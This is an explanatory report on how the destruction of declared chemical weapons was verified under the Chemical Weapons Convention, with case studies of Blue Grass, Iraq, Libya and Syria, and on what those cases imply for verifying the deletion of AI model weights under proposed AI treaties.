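# Verifying the destruction of chemical weapons and the deletion of AI model weights

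## What it means to eliminate a chemical weapon or an AI model

Verified elimination is the part of arms control in which a state destroys weapons it has agreed to give up and an outside body checks that it has done so. Chemical weapons are the main example. States reported their stockpiles to an international inspectorate and destroyed them while its inspectors watched, and in July 2023 the inspectorate confirmed that the last reported weapon had been destroyed. Researchers have more recently begun to draft treaties that would limit advanced artificial intelligence. Such a treaty might require a particular AI model to be eliminated, but a model is a computer file that its owner can copy perfectly in seconds.

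### The ban on possessing chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties, according to *Article III*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each party agrees never to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons. The convention also bans military preparations to use them and helping anyone else break the rules.

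The Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, to receive the parties' declarations, inspect the sites they name and monitor destruction. Its inspectorate is small for a worldwide treaty, fielding about 100 international civil servants according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

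The term "chemical weapon" covers toxic chemicals and the precursors used to make them, the munitions that release them, and equipment designed for use with those munitions. Each of these counts as a weapon even without the others. A toxic chemical is not a chemical weapon if its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast this with AI, because sarin has no civilian use while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The contrast is fair for sarin but weaker for precursors, many of which have ordinary industrial uses. A treaty that names one AI model avoids most of the difficulty of dual use, because inspectors need only recognise the model, not judge how dangerous it is.

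An older agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, prohibits the use of poisonous gases in war, but a state can obey it and still keep a stockpile. The Convention forbids parties to "retain" chemical weapons at all. A party that joins with weapons in storage cannot keep them, use them or give them away, so it must destroy them. The Convention also states this duty explicitly. The duty applies to weapons that a party owns or possesses, to weapons anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and to any that it abandoned on another party's territory. Parties must destroy their production facilities as well.

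Within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for a state, that state must declare whether it has chemical weapons and, if so, give their precise location, total quantity and a detailed inventory. It must then give inspectors immediate access to the weapons, and from that point it may move them only to a destruction facility. It must begin destroying them within two years. The original deadline for finishing was ten years after the Convention first entered into force.

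Breaches of the two kinds of ban also leave different evidence. Chemical attacks leave casualties and residues, and often have witnesses. A forbidden stockpile can sit in a locked building for decades without any outward sign, which is why the Convention relies heavily on declarations and on access to declared sites.

### What model weights are and where copies sit

Current AI models are neural networks, which are programs that pass information through many layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the calculation affects the next. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a model's behaviour emerges from its weights rather than being written by engineers by hand. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions to trillions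 of these weights. Anyone who obtains the finished weights can run the model on suitable chips with fairly standard software, without repeating the expensive training process.

The example used from here on is a treaty that orders one developer to eliminate a model with one trillion parameters, which are the weights and a few similar numbers. If each parameter takes up 8 bits, the file is 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte, and fits on an ordinary portable drive. A 400-gigabit link, a type common inside data centres, carries 400 billion bits a second, so it can move the file in about 20 seconds. The times below are calculated the same way and assume that the link runs at full speed.

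| Bits per parameter | File size | 400 gigabits a second | 25 gigabits a second | 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 40 seconds | about 11 minutes | about 4.5 hours |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 20 seconds | about 5 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 10 seconds | under 3 minutes | about 1.1 hours |

A developer in normal operation will have many copies of a model, most of them for routine reasons. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so engineers regularly save the unfinished model, as a checkpoint, in case a machine fails. Checkpoints usually include extra data needed to resume training, and each can be several times the size of the finished weights. The developer puts the finished model in its main storage and copies it from there into backups. To answer users' requests, the developer also loads the model onto inference servers, the machines that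 run a trained model. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so one running copy of the example model needs two such servers, and a popular service runs many copies at once.

Engineers also make compressed versions by rounding each weight to fewer bits. The result is smaller and cheaper to run but loses some quality. A deletion order would have to cover these versions explicitly. Otherwise the developer could erase the 8-bit original, keep a 4-bit version that does nearly everything it did, and claim to have complied.

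Monitoring can create more copies of a model. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require a party that trains a model above a certain size to give the treaty's technical body checkpoints on request, including the final model. That body could also test models at its own facilities. An order to eliminate a model would then have to cover the technical body's copies too.

An AI model is eliminated only when no usable copy survives anywhere, because one remaining copy can replace the others within minutes. A state that destroys 99 of its 100 tonnes of nerve agent gives up nearly all of its ability to use it, but a developer that deletes 99 of 100 copies of a model loses no capability. Deleting more copies therefore does not reduce the danger in proportion.

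### Correctness, completeness and the two parties to a check

Inspectors call a declaration correct if everything listed in it is as described, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it.

Suppose a state declares 100 one-tonne containers of mustard agent at a depot. Inspectors can test whether the declaration is correct by counting the containers and taking samples. Inspecting that depot cannot show whether the declaration is complete, because the state may have undeclared containers elsewhere. In the AI example, suppose the developer lists 200 copies of the model on named machines. Inspectors can examine those machines and compare each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with that of the model named in the treaty. Every listed copy could pass this check, but the declaration would still be incomplete if there were another copy on a former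 employee's drive or in a forgotten cloud account.

The Convention provides for initial declarations that turn out to be incomplete. A party that later discovers more weapons must report, secure and destroy them through the same process. The Convention also lets a party leave out weapons that it buried before 1977 and has not dug up, and weapons dumped at sea before 1985. A declaration can therefore be legally complete without accounting for every chemical weapon that still exists.

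Verification involves a prover, which claims to have complied, and a verifier, which tests that claim without relying on the prover's word. Under the Convention, the prover is the state that declared the weapons and the verifier is the OPCW. In the AI example, the prover is the developer and the verifier is the inspectorate set up by the treaty. In practice, the prover in the AI case may not be a single party. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a possible US–China agreement on monitoring AI training and points out that states would make the promise, but laboratories, cloud providers and chip manufacturers, each with its own secrets, would carry out much of it. A government could report in good faith that a model had been deleted, unaware that one of its companies had kept a copy.

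Daley also draws on arms control research to argue that the access that reassures a verifier can expose things the prover has good reason to hide. Weights are an extreme case because an inspector who takes home the file has the whole model, not just a sample as with mustard agent. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from training facilities.

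How sure the verifier has to be is also partly a political question. Daley writes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while the United States was asking for seven. Both figures came from political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not from seismology. A deletion treaty would need the same kind of judgement.

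### What draft AI agreements provide for existing models

None of the fifteen articles in the most detailed recent draft of a treaty against dangerous AI requires anyone to delete existing model weights. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, published the full text with commentary in November 2025. A conference version of the paper followed in July 2026.

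The draft agreement's opening article has each party promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence. It has no equivalent of the Convention's word "retain", so it does not ban possession, which would imply a duty to destroy. The draft restricts training, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as "post-training" and has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP.

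People may therefore keep and run the models they already have, but may not improve them much. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have openly released the weights of many of these. According to the commentary, it is not feasible to stop people from using them, but it is feasible to stop large modifications. The commentary also says that existing services such as ChatGPT may legitimately keep running, provided the chips are supervised.

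The draft agreement provides for certified destruction only for hardware. A broken or surplus AI chip counts as a working one until the technical body has coordinated certification of its destruction. A state that withdraws from the agreement must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable, and must cooperate in showing that it can no longer train or deploy dangerous systems. The draft does not mention the weights that such a state would still have. A party that discovers a forbidden training run must report and halt it, but the draft has no rule for the partly trained model and so does not require its deletion.

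MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies the emphasis on hardware by noting that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while AI chips come from a handful of suppliers. The approach works better against illegal training than against possession of an existing model. Only clusters larger than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, must be in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, which makes illegal training on them impractical. But two eight-chip servers can sit outside declared facilities and have enough memory to run the one-terabyte model today, and storing the file takes no AI chips.

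Other recent proposals also concentrate on training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from an upper limit on training computation and asks when the parties should raise it. The agreement in Daley's article would require large training runs to be declared in advance and would let development continue. These are analyses, not treaty texts, and Finke cites several other proposals, so the MIRI draft cannot be taken to represent the whole field. Part of the reason for the focus on training may be that, as Finke observes, most proposals to limit AI development expect the limits to end eventually. A training cap is easy to lift, whereas a developer that has deleted every copy of a model must pay to train it again.

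The MIRI draft also depends on training stopping before anyone builds a system that is catastrophic merely to run. Scher and colleagues concede that once such a system exists, controls would have to cover its use as well. As of August 2025 they did not think existing models obviously posed this problem, but that judgement has become harder to rely on. Persuasion's essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* reports that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, and that US export controls later forced the company to disable both Mythos and a scaled-back version. Disabling a model closes the service but leaves the weights file in place. A treaty to eliminate the file would need to ban keeping it, require every copy to be declared and provide some means of checking both. The MIRI draft contains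 none of these provisions for weights.

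## How the destruction of declared chemical weapons was verified

Part IV(A) of the Convention's Verification Annex sets out the rules for checking that a state has destroyed its chemical weapons. Inspectors track each declared weapon from its storage bunker to the waste left after destruction. They repeatedly compare what they find with figures the state has already given them, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to keep its records consistent for years.

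### From the declared inventory to the destruction plant

A state's declaration must be detailed enough for inspectors to check it against the contents of a bunker. Part IV(A), as published by the OPCW, requires the name and coordinates of each storage site and a diagram that marks its bunkers. For each chemical, the state lists the types and calibres of munition, the number of each, the nominal weight of agent in one item and the total weight at the site. Binary weapons hold two ingredients that react to form the agent. A state must declare them as the amount of agent they would produce at a 100% yield, which prevents it from understating its stockpile by assuming a lower one.

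Inspectors visit soon afterwards to confirm the quantities and the identity of the chemicals. During the count, they seal the stocks so that any removal will be evident. Otherwise, staff could hide a shortage in one bunker by bringing in munitions already counted in another. The inspectors normally remove the seals once the count is complete. They can also select munitions for sampling and attach a unique tag to each that shows any attempt to remove or alter it. Sampling may have to wait until the destruction schedule makes it practical, but it must take place before destruction operations end.

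The site is closed to all movements except shipments for destruction. Staff may do routine maintenance under OPCW monitoring, but they may not replace a munition's agent or body. Inspectors return at times the state cannot predict, with 48 hours' notice. On arrival they receive current figures for each building and decide whether to count the whole site or only certain buildings or types of weapon.

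Verification of the destruction begins long before the plant starts up. The state gives the OPCW piping and instrument drawings, flow rates, temperatures, pressures and the designed efficiency of the process. The OPCW's staff must complete a draft inspection plan at least 270 days before destruction begins and make a first visit at least 240 days before. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states that oversees the organisation's work, then reviews the plan. Inspectors get access at least 60 days before the start to supervise installation of their instruments, test them and carry out a final engineering review. Before destruction begins, they can therefore work out where chemical agent might leave the process.

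Once destruction is under way, the state must give the inspectors at the plant at least four hours' written notice before each shipment leaves storage. The notice covers the types and quantities on board, the expected times of departure and arrival, and whether the load includes tagged munitions. Inspectors verify the arrival and count the shipment again before it is destroyed.

Inspectors have access to the plant for as long as it is destroying weapons, and they monitor it in person and with instruments. They can check what is in the temporary holding area, how much of each weapon enters the process and what comes out. They also check that workers have mutilated the metal parts so that nobody can refill them. They may follow the plant's own laboratory analyses and ask for samples, and they can use readings from its ordinary instruments if they can authenticate the data. At the end of each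 active phase, they check the count of weapons still in storage.

### What counts as destruction

The Convention defines destruction as a process that converts chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons, and that makes munitions and other devices irreversibly unusable. "Essentially" applies only to the chemicals. Chemists can reverse many reactions with enough time and equipment, so an absolute standard might have ruled out good methods. Cutting up or crushing a shell can meet an absolute standard.

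Each state chooses how to destroy its chemical weapons, but it may not dump them in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. These methods pollute, and they would also be hard to verify, because inspectors cannot easily measure what a pit fire has left unburned and a state could dig up buried shells later.

Under the definition, the products of destruction only have to be unsuitable for weapons, so they can still be toxic or corrosive. A state that meets the definition loses its stock of weapons but keeps its knowledge of how to make the agent, and could start again with fresh ingredients. The separate duty to eliminate production facilities addresses that risk. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2023), fourteen states had declared 97 of these facilities, destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to permitted uses.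 Nine of the converted plants were still under verification at the end of October 2023.

### One sarin rocket at Blue Grass

The United States produced the M55 rocket between 1959 and 1965 and filled many of them with sarin, a nerve agent that the military calls GB. The first sarin rockets arrived at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky in the early 1960s, according to the U.S. Army's *GB rockets transported for destruction*. The depot eventually held 51,740 of them, about half of the 101,764 munitions listed in the *Blue Grass Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026) by PEO ACWA, the American defence office that oversaw the plant.

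Inspectors checked stored rockets by counting them. The U.S. Army's *BGCA treaty office keeps nation in compliance* describes teams of typically five people, each from a different country, who put on protective gear and counted the weapons in every bunker. They compared the totals with the Army's inventory database and shipping documents. They came about once a year while the depot was only storing weapons and twice a year during destruction. The depot had received 25 of these inspections by April 2021, according to the Garrard Central Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Inspection A Success*. In the 25th, the team accounted for every weapon in storage and reviewed the papers for all shipments since the previous October.

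The depot's treaty staff also kept a weekly record of what was in storage, what had moved and what the plant had destroyed. This is a simple form of material balance, an account in which quantities produced or acquired must equal quantities used, lost, destroyed and still held. The Blue Grass account started from the declared stock, so it would have balanced even if the United States had hidden other weapons.

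Sarin rockets began moving to the plant in June 2022, according to the U.S. Army's *BGCA supports delivery of final GB rockets*. Video captions published by DVIDS, the American military's media service, describe the next steps. A truck brought the rockets in sealed transport containers. Workers tested the air inside each container for leaked agent before opening it, then examined each rocket with a scanner much like an X-ray machine. A conveyor carried the rocket into a room built to contain explosions, where a machine cut it in two and separated the warhead from the motor. Other machines punched holes in the warhead and drained the sarin.

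The plant then mixed the sarin with water and a caustic, as the Blue Grass Chemical Stockpile Outreach Office's *Last Chemical Weapon Destroyed at Blue Grass Army Depot* (2023) explains. Bechtel's *Kentucky plant begins nerve agent rocket destruction campaign* identifies the reagents for the plant's VX rockets, which held a different nerve agent, as hot water and sodium hydroxide. With sodium hydroxide the basic reaction for sarin is:

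C₄H₁₀FO₂P + 2 NaOH → C₄H₁₀NaO₃P + NaF + H₂O

Sarin is poisonous because its fluorine atom breaks away easily in the body, which lets the rest of the molecule attach to and disable an enzyme that controls the nerves. In the reactor, hydroxide replaces the fluorine, leaving a far less toxic phosphorus salt along with sodium fluoride and water.

Inspectors can also check the quantities of chemicals that the reaction uses and produces. Based on molecular weights, each tonne of pure sarin uses up at least 570 kilograms of sodium hydroxide and yields about 300 kilograms of sodium fluoride. If operators claimed to have neutralised a tonne of sarin but had secretly drawn off half, the tank would contain about 150 kilograms too little sodium fluoride. They could add fluoride from another source, but they would have to do so in a plant monitored by instruments and inspectors.

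The liquid product is called hydrolysate. According to the Outreach Office, it went to the holding tanks only after the plant had confirmed that the agent was destroyed. The test for leftover agent also had to be developed. The National Academies' *Interim Design Assessment for the Blue Grass Chemical Agent Destruction Pilot Plant* (2005) describes plans to try out a method for measuring VX in hydrolysate, using material made from VX stored at another American site. The main plant destroyed its first munition about fifteen years later.

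Tanker trucks took the hydrolysate to a commercial hazardous waste plant in Texas for further treatment. Uncontaminated rocket motors went to Alabama, where the Army destroyed them in a static detonation chamber, a heated vessel that destroys munitions whole. The drained warheads still contained traces of sarin, so robots sealed each one in a labelled container for storage and later destruction at Blue Grass.

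The table below applies the inspectors' rights under Part IV(A) to this route.

| Stage | What an inspector could check | What a mismatch might indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Storage bunker | Number of rockets against the inventory; condition of any tags | Removal from storage |
| Transport | Types and quantities in the shipping notice against the count on arrival | Diversion on the road |
| Sampling of a tagged rocket | Identity of the chemical inside | A substitute filling |
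| Draining | Quantity of agent collected against the declared filling | Earlier removal of agent |
| Neutralisation | Caustic used, fluoride formed, sarin left in the hydrolysate | Incomplete destruction or diversion inside the plant |
| Warheads and motors | Number of containers, and their eventual destruction | Retention of reusable parts |

Sampling detects large-scale fraud more reliably than it detects a few substitutions. If 1 per cent of the 51,740 rockets had contained water, inspectors who sampled 300 at random would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only ten rockets had contained water, the same sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance. Draining makes a few substitutions easier to detect because the main plant emptied every rocket it processed, so each fake would have left the tank a little short of sarin.

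A mismatch would not have proved cheating, since old munitions change in storage. PEO ACWA reports that by 2007 three steel containers of sarin at the depot held a mixture of agent and its breakdown products. Mustard agent had partly solidified in many of the artillery shells, which made them impossible to drain reliably. The plant destroyed all 15,492 of these shells in a static detonation chamber. Inspectors could still count the shells going in and examine the scrap coming out, but they had no drained agent to measure and no hydrolysate to test, so they relied more heavily on counts and on samples taken beforehand.

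On 7 July 2023 workers put the last sarin rocket on the conveyor. The Garrard Central Record reported that inspectors returned to the depot on 9 August and verified that no chemical munitions remained in storage there. The July announcement marked the end of the complete weapons, but drained warheads were still awaiting destruction. PEO ACWA classed these both as contaminated waste and as components of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors tracked them until the plant destroyed the last one on 11 September 2025.

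Most of the public detail about Blue Grass comes from the Army and its contractors, which had a strong incentive to describe the operation as smooth. For example, *Blue Grass Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction*, a page by the contractor Parsons, states that a rotating group of treaty inspectors observed all of the work. The independent evidence is the OPCW's own confirmation.

### The global totals

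The OPCW (2023) reported that it had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of stockpiled chemical weapons since 1997. The two decimal places probably reflect bookkeeping rather than precise weighing, since states declare a nominal filling for each munition. Nearly all of the total, 70,494 tonnes, was in Category 1, which covers weapons based on the chemicals that the Convention controls most strictly, including sarin and mustard agent. Another 1,811 tonnes was in Category 2, which covers weapons based on other chemicals. States also destroyed 417,833 items in Category 3, which consists of unfilled munitions and specialised equipment and does not count towards the tonnage.

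Eight states had declared these stockpiles. Russia's was the largest, at 39,967 tonnes, or about 55 per cent of the total, and the OPCW (2017) announced its complete destruction in September 2017. The United States (2023) told the Executive Council that it had contributed $3 billion to this work. Blue Grass held about 1.8 per cent of the 29,918 tons that the United States declared in 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Begins Final CW Destruction*.

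The total leaves out weapons that one state abandoned on another's territory. By the end of October 2023, searchers had recovered 110,189 chemical weapons that Japan had left in China, and Japan had destroyed 83,705 of them.

Verification took a great deal of labour. The OPCW's *Speech at the 26th Chemical Weapons Demilitarisation Conference (CWD)* (2024) reports 2,053 inspections. NACWC's *Destruction*, from India's national authority for the Convention, gives the same number and reports that the inspections covered 46 destruction facilities and took 236,150 inspector-days. That is an average of 115 inspector-days per inspection and a little over three per tonne of weapons. Spread evenly over 26 years, it equals about 25 inspectors on duty every day, a quarter of the present inspectorate.

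### The missed deadline

For the Convention's original members, the ten-year deadline for destroying Category 1 weapons fell on 29 April 2007. The Annex also set interim targets of 1 per cent after three years, 20 per cent after five and 45 per cent after seven. A state that could not finish in time could ask to extend the deadline to 15 years at most, which was 29 April 2012.

The United States finished more than 11 years after that limit, and Russia more than five. Ahmet Üzümcü, who became the OPCW's Director-General in July 2010 while members were arguing about what to do, recalls that there was no legal basis for a further extension (Uzumcu, 2024). After long and sometimes fierce debate, he writes, the members adopted a decision that let the major possessors continue, with some additional transparency. American documents often call 30 September 2023 the "treaty commitment date", but the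 United States committed itself to that date later, and it does not appear in the Convention. In its 2023 statement, the United States maintained that it had finished in accordance with its obligations and the OPCW's decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the Annex's words "in no case", though the other members had agreed to let the work continue.

Construction caused much of the delay at Blue Grass. It started in 2006, and the depot destroyed its first munition under the main programme in June 2019, seven years after the final deadline. The OPCW said in a 2024 speech that destroying chemical weapons proved much harder and more expensive than expected, because states had to protect people and the environment.

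The delay did little harm to verification itself. Under the Annex, inspections of a storage site continue until the last weapon has left it, so inspectors kept counting the rockets at Blue Grass after 2012 as they had before. The overdue weapons were still declared, and inspectors knew where they were stored. But the United States and Russia kept usable weapons for years longer than the treaty allowed, and inspectors could only document that. The delay also meant paying for more inspections, and it gave munitions more time to leak or their contents more time to change in ways that complicated the final measurements.

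### The physical basis of the checks

Inspectors could rely on this procedure because chemical agents have mass. A tonne of sarin needs corrosion-resistant containers, and moving it takes trucks and trained crews. If someone removes it, the depot has a tonne less. The count on arrival at the plant is also informative because a rocket that has reached the plant is no longer in its bunker, whereas a computer file can be sent somewhere new and still remain where it was.

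Most of the agent at Blue Grass was also in standard munitions that a small team could count by hand. Inspectors could detect a missing rocket by counting the 51,740 that held sarin, without weighing the agent inside. They could take samples from some of the rockets, and they knew roughly how much agent each one should release when the plant drained it.

Destruction also leaves chemical evidence. Neutralising sarin produces other substances in predictable proportions, and a laboratory can measure these and any remaining sarin. Destruction does not have to be complete, because a trace of nerve agent in a drained warhead is hazardous to workers but too small to rebuild a stockpile.

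## Completeness: weapons that were never declared

The OPCW's confirmation of July 2023 applied only to stockpiles that states had declared. Britain's representative, Roper, likewise welcomed the destruction of "all declared chemical weapon stockpiles" in *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties to the Convention, so the confirmation did not cover any chemical weapons they may hold. South Korea's government has estimated the North Korean stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes.

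The confirmation also left out the weapons that Japan abandoned in China, and their count has risen since. By the end of August 2025, the declared total had reached 163,714, of which Japan had destroyed 133,659, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). The Director-General, Fernando Arias, told members that they could not consider the world's chemical weapons destroyed until this work was finished.

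Governments that have promised to disarm can also leave weapons out of their declarations. Iraq, Libya and Syria all did so, and outsiders took four to thirteen years to learn what was missing.

### Iraq: destruction without witnesses

After the Gulf War, in April 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and to let inspectors from a new UN commission, UNSCOM, supervise their destruction. Iraq declared part of its arsenal. That summer its officials destroyed much of the rest with no inspector present, and they admitted this only in March 1992.

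UNSCOM handled Iraq's declared weapons much as the OPCW later handled stockpiles elsewhere. Between 1992 and 1994, its teams supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 38,000 filled and empty munitions. For the weapons Iraq had destroyed on its own, the teams had only Iraq's account and any remains in the ground.

The inspectors therefore turned the material balance into a method of investigation. The account at Blue Grass began with the declared stock. In Iraq the inspectors tried to work out independently how much there had been to begin with, and then calculated what was missing:

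unaccounted for = produced or imported − used − destroyed − still held

Inspectors estimated imports from suppliers' invoices and bank records, and production from the size of the plants and interviews with staff. Military records gave them some idea of how much had been used. They tested claims of destruction by digging at the sites where weapons had reportedly been destroyed.

This approach first worked against Iraq's biological programme. UNSCOM learned from suppliers that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient that laboratories use to culture bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed around 200 kilograms a year. Iraq had no good explanation for the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had run a biological weapons programme.

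The method worked best for missiles. Iraq had bought 819 Scud missiles from the Soviet Union and claimed to have secretly destroyed 85 of them. Inspectors excavated the wreckage and identified the engines of 83. By 1997 they had accounted for all but two of the 819. They could do this because the supplier knew the original total and the engines carried serial numbers that can survive an explosion.

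Iraq made its own chemical agent, so no supplier could confirm the total. Iraq declared that it had produced about 3,900 tonnes, most of which it had used or loaded into weapons during its war with Iran in the 1980s. An error of 5 per cent in that figure would amount to nearly 200 tonnes.

Digging could settle little about VX, the most lethal agent that Iraq made. Iraq at first denied producing VX in quantity and later admitted to making 3.9 tonnes. It claimed to have poured the last 1.5 tonnes onto the ground in 1991. UNSCOM's samples from the dump site contained traces of a VX breakdown product and a stabiliser, which fitted Iraq's claim, but chemists could not tell from them how much VX Iraq had dumped. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors when they returned to Iraq in 2002, told the Security Council in February 2003 that his experts had little hope of measuring material poured into the ground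 years earlier. He still wanted documents and testimony from the people involved.

A defector and a cache of documents had already transformed the investigation once. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials then led inspectors to a chicken farm that held hundreds of thousands of pages of weapons documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them. Iraq later admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Kamel told UNSCOM that he had ordered all the chemical and biological weapons destroyed. He was largely right, but the inspectors had no way to confirm it.

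A new document could also increase the amount unaccounted for. In 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi air force record of the chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988, but Iraqi officials took it back and did not hand it over until late 2002. It listed about 13,000 bombs, whereas Iraq had declared using 19,500. This left another 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, or about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Blix warned the Council not to conclude that these bombs existed, but he could not rule it out. Iraq might have miscounted, or the record might have been incomplete.

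Inspectors also reopened a disposal site where Iraq claimed to have destroyed 157 bombs filled with biological agents, and eventually identified well over a hundred of them. Blix pointed out in March 2003 that even a perfect excavation would show only how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there, not how many it had made.

The United States and its allies invaded that month, and the inspectors never finished their work. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then spent over a year searching the occupied country, reading captured files and interviewing detained officials. Its *Comprehensive Report* (2004) judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical munitions afterwards.

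Even this search missed some munitions. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 old chemical munitions in Iraq between 2004 and 2011. They dated from before 1991 and many had corroded, but some still injured the soldiers who handled them. The munitions did not amount to the active programme that the invading governments had alleged. Iraq's central claim was true, but its inventory was incomplete, probably in part because its officials had lost track of munitions.

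A developer that deleted its copies of a model before inspectors arrived would be in Iraq's position, but with less evidence. Iraq could point to wreckage and contaminated soil, which supported its account but didn't prove the quantities, so a suspicious government could interpret every gap as a hidden weapon. An overwritten drive holds no identifiable fragments of the deleted file. Inspectors should therefore insist on being present for the deletion, and a developer that expected to be doubted would have reason to want them there.

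### Libya: shells that inspectors had not been told about

Libya joined the Convention in early 2004, weeks after its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced chemical and nuclear weapons. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent stored in bulk, around 1,400 tonnes of precursors and more than 3,500 unfilled aerial bombs, which it crushed that spring under OPCW supervision. According to its declaration, Libya then had mustard agent but no filled munitions.

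Rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011. That November the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons, and inspectors examined them the following January. The find included more than 500 artillery shells and a few aerial bombs, all filled with mustard agent. Libya finished destroying them in January 2014.

These munitions held about 1.3 tonnes of agent, or roughly 5 per cent of Libya's mustard. The omission was small by weight, but Gaddafi's government had left out the weapons its army could have fired at once. OPCW inspectors had been visiting the declared stock for years, but it did not include the shells.

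### Syria: a declaration that kept changing

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed many people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, as Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports. In 2014, foreign ships carried the chemicals abroad to be destroyed. The OPCW verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

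Inspectors never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to resolve the gaps in it, and over the following years Syria amended it more than a dozen times. The team reported 26 outstanding issues, of which it had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agent and munitions that Syria had not declared or that inspectors could not verify.

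Laboratory samples raised some of these issues. Syria had said that it never finished building al-Sayed, an underground plant west of Homs for mixing sarin and filling munitions. Soil from the site contained traces of sarin's main ingredients, according to *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020). Syrian officials offered several explanations, including that they had fitted the site with contaminated equipment from elsewhere, but the inspectors found none scientifically plausible. The samples showed that the declaration was wrong about al-Sayed, but not how much sarin Syria had mixed there or where it had gone.

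Attacks provided further evidence. In 2020 OPCW investigators blamed Bashar al-Assad's government for two sarin attacks on Ltamenah in 2017, three years after the declared stockpile had left the country. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) infers that Syria had either kept some sarin back or resumed making it. Either would have broken the Convention, but only keeping sarin back would mean that the original declaration had left it out. A chlorine attack on Douma in 2018, which Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) also lists, is weaker evidence of hidden stocks, because chlorine is a common industrial chemical that states may lawfully hold.

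The inspectors had unusually broad powers in Syria. A September 2013 decision let them visit any site that another member state linked to the programme, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted. But they still needed Syrian officials to let them in and answer truthfully. In October 2025, Arias described the result to the Executive Council as "12 years of obstruction and deception".

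After Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited the inspectors back. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved. Between March 2025 and May 2026 its teams visited more than 20 locations and took 19 samples. At that pace they would need about six years to visit 100. Air strikes by a neighbouring country postponed one trip in July 2025, and the threat of attack forced the teams out of Syria for several weeks in spring 2026.

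Some evidence disappeared before anyone could secure it. In early 2026, the authorities reported that 75 undeclared cylinders had gone missing from a site near Aleppo, and the army opened an investigation. At another location, inspectors sampled decaying barrels buried in the soil and found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. A second set of samples from the same barrels contained another agent.

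The largest find came in May 2026, when a team visited undeclared sites in the northern coastal area and the centre of the country. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, announced that the team had found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs. The team also found ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces had used to make sarin. The bombs matched the type dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, and the rockets were the type fired at Ghouta in 2013.

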